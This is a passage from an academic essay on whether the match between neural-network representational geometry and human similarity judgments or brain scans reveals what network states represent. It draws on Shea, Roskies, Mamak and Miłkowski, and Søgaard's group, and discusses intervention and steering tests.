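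### Whether the network uses its geometry

Changing the pictures can show which properties a network responds to, but not whether the resulting geometry affects what the network does. Nicholas Shea holds that a correspondence can help determine content only if the system uses it. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, by Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, draws on Shea's account, in which internal states have content because of their role in guiding successful behavior. That role can come from learning or design as well as from evolution.

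The last part matters for artificial networks, which did not evolve. Philosophers test such theories with Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy has no history, so a theory based on evolutionary history implies that its states are about nothing. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures. A network in training also changes in response to success and failure, so it might acquire content without deriving any from people.

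A network may not use the geometry that matches people's judgments. In the original toy network, suppose the next layer calls something an animal if the first unit's activation is above 2, and ignores the other three units. That activation is 4 for the dog and the salmon, 3 for the wolf and 0 for the truck. The correlation of 0.71 with people's judgments was calculated from all four units, so it describes a pattern that the network never uses.

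Kriegeskorte and Kievit hold that later stages of processing can use such distances, but Roskies's main reservation about RSA is that it doesn't show whether they do. She gives the example of a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Its activity also contains enough information to tell other kinds of object apart, but this doesn't show that the brain uses the region to recognize them.

Roskies calls the structures that RSA finds *provisional* representations. They have some features of real representations, but researchers still have to identify the physical states that carry the content and show that the brain uses them. Linking the structures more closely to behavior can help show this use. In a study by Ian Charest and colleagues, differences between people's brain geometries for familiar objects predicted differences between their similarity judgments. One would expect this if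 people used the geometry to make the judgments, though a correlation can't prove that they did.

Artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A brain scanner measures blood flow in pieces of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons, whereas researchers can record every unit of an open network. They can also change the units to test whether the network uses the geometry.

### Why the clusters look like a taxonomy

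Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, think that geometry can reveal more about content than these reservations suggest. They start from the finding that brain geometries in people and monkeys tend to form nested groups, such as faces within animate things. An arbitrary code wouldn't produce such groups. In a computer's memory, for example, two similar pictures need not have similar addresses. They propose that brains instead carry information through correspondences, in which relations among states preserve relations among things.

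They define an exact correspondence between two classifications. Suppose one classifies pictures by what they show, and the other classifies activation patterns by the cluster they fall in. Let f(*b*) be the picture that caused pattern *b*, and let g(*a*) be the cluster paired with category *a*. The correspondence is exact if, for every pattern and category,

f(*b*) belongs to *a* if and only if *b* belongs to g(*a*)

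In practice the match is usually partial. If, out of 100 pictures, the dog cluster misses two pictures of dogs and includes three of other things, the condition for dogs holds for 95 of the 100 patterns.

Mamak and Miłkowski distinguish this correspondence between the world and a geometry from the correspondence between two geometries. They also argue that a brain has networks of many correspondences at once. One processing stream could classify the same activity by shape and another by motion, and the system could compare the results to detect mistakes.

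When human similarity judgments are the reference, representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how closely the network's geometry matches the geometry of those judgments. The claim that a network state is about dogs also depends on how the network's geometry corresponds to the world, which this comparison does not measure.

Mamak and Miłkowski argue that efficiency could explain why there are clusters, but not why the clusters fit meaningful categories. But in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, networks learn such categories because many properties vary together, and people may do so for the same reason. If this explains the clusters, they show that a system has learned from properties that vary together, but not that it uses the clusters as representations.

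Mamak and Miłkowski accept that similarity isn't enough for representation. They require the system to use the content and to be able to detect errors in it. By their account, a frog's "bug detectors" may represent nothing if the frog can't tell that it has swallowed a dummy. An image classifier that never compares its answer with other information would seem to fail these requirements too, even if its geometry matched people's perfectly.

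### Mistakes that a match can't identify

Landau and Keren's main objection to inferring content from alignment is that correlations can't distinguish error from accurate representation. If a horse in poor light produces the state that dogs usually produce, the state could be wrongly representing the horse as a dog, or accurately representing it as "a dog, or a horse in poor light". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

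Comparing a network with people doesn't show what the network's states represent, because the same question arises about people's states. Using human judgments as the reference can also raise a network's score for making a mistake. If people mistake a horse in a photograph for a dog, they will judge the photograph similar to photographs of dogs. A network that makes the same mistake will then score higher than one that recognizes the horse.

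Roskies suggests that geometry can still give some guidance about error. One study found a gradient in the inferior temporal cortex from harmless animals to predators. Suppose a person saw a picture of a mouse, and the activity in this region was close to the patterns for lions, tigers and bears, while other regions placed the mouse correctly. She thinks researchers could then say that the person misrepresented the mouse as dangerous. The case would be stronger if the person also ran away. But the position alone doesn't make this an error. Researchers can recognize the error because they know that mice are harmless and that running from a mouse doesn't serve the person's goals.

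In a theory based on function, what a network's states are for determines what counts as an error. A classifier trained to name dogs makes a mistake when it answers "dog" to a photograph of a horse, even if everyone who looks at the photograph agrees with it. People supplied that standard by writing the labels. A network trained to predict the next view in a simulated maze has a standard that doesn't depend on human categories, because its predictions can be checked against the next view.

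### Matching structure and the meaning of words

Anders Søgaard's group is more optimistic. Its study *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) argues that structural similarity can ground the content of a language model's words. The researchers compared 14 language models with brain scans of people reading a Harry Potter story or listening to other stories. They used about 950 examples to learn a mapping from the scans to a model's word vectors, then tested it on other words.

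In the best cases, the ten nearest candidates from a vocabulary of 1,291 words included the correct word about 25% of the time. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, and the older fastText vectors succeeded about 6% of the time. Larger models generally matched the scans better.

Li and colleagues then answer the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection to a theory of Bertrand Russell's. It is almost empty to claim only that *some* relation among words has the same structure as a relation among things. Someone could pair words with animals at random and define two words as "close" whenever their partners are closely related. The words would then match the animals' family tree perfectly.

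A good answer to the charge of triviality is that researchers who compare geometries can't invent the relation. They compare which words are nearest neighbors in the model with which are nearest neighbors in the brain scans, and those neighbors can fail to match. A match is therefore a real finding, but it is still a match between a model and a brain.

Li and colleagues also suggest that similarity carries over "by transitivity" from brains and language models to other languages and to vision models. This would hold for exact matches, but two partial matches, such as two correlations of 0.7, don't guarantee a third.

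Their claim about content requires that the system use the distances, which brings their view close to those of Shea, Roskies, and Mamak and Miłkowski. The match with brain scans doesn't test this condition. A language model probably uses some of its distances, because words with similar vectors tend to lead to similar predictions, but researchers would have to show that it uses the particular distances that match.

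### Testing use by changing the network

A researcher can test whether a network uses the distances between its states by changing a state and checking how the network's answers change. For example, the researcher could move the toy network's wolf vector, (3, 4, 1, 0), halfway to the dog vector, (4, 3, 1, 0), giving (3.5, 3.5, 1, 0). If the network uses the distance between the two vectors, its answers about the wolf should shift toward those it gives about dogs. As a control, the researcher could also move the wolf vector equally far in random directions. If those moves had just as much effect, the first result would show only that the network is sensitive to disturbance.

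Researchers can do something similar in language models, where they call it steering. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) applies it to judgments about three concepts at a time. The models had to judge similarity either by kind or by size. A mouse goes with an elephant by kind but with a key by size.

The study compares four ways of steering a model. One is simply to tell the model in the prompt which kind of similarity to use. The other three change the activations while the prompt stays neutral:

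- **Task vectors** carry the activations that a task produces over to a new prompt.
- **DiffMean** adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break activations down into separate features, which a researcher can then strengthen or weaken.

Keeping the prompt neutral makes this design useful for questions about content. If a model switches from choosing by kind to choosing by size after a change in its activations, the prompt can't be the reason, so something in the activations must affect which similarities the model uses. An ordinary comparison of dissimilarity matrices can't show this. Producing the same switch with a prompt alone would be weaker evidence, because it wouldn't identify the states responsible.

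Even successful steering doesn't show what the changed states represent. A state that matches people's judgments of size might represent size or what people tend to say about size. Because researchers can measure size, they could choose objects whose sizes people often misjudge and check whether the steered model's answers match people's judgments or the measurements.

### When people and the world disagree

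A network that copies people's judgments will repeat their mistakes, as with Reno and the state borders. People also usually group crocodiles with lizards, although crocodiles are more closely related to robins. Suppose a researcher finds 100 sets of three species in which people's similarity judgments conflict with DNA. A network that agrees with people on 90 of them has learned human groupings, or the visible features behind them. A network that agrees with DNA on 90 would score poorly against the human judgments, but its similarities would reflect descent more accurately.

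A state can be checked against the world only after someone has said what it is supposed to represent. Grouping the crocodile with the lizard is correct as a claim about body shape but not as a claim about descent. To decide which of the two the state represents, the researcher has to know what the network uses it for. If changing the state alters the network's predictions about a species' genes but not its predictions about the animal's outline, the state more likely represents descent.

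A language model could still have learned from biology textbooks that crocodiles are related to birds. Its knowledge would then come from people, though not from those who made the similarity judgments. Testing the model on species that biologists sequenced after its training ended would reduce this risk. If it used their DNA to correctly place species that laypeople and older classifications had placed wrongly, the answer could not have come from anyone's similarity judgments.
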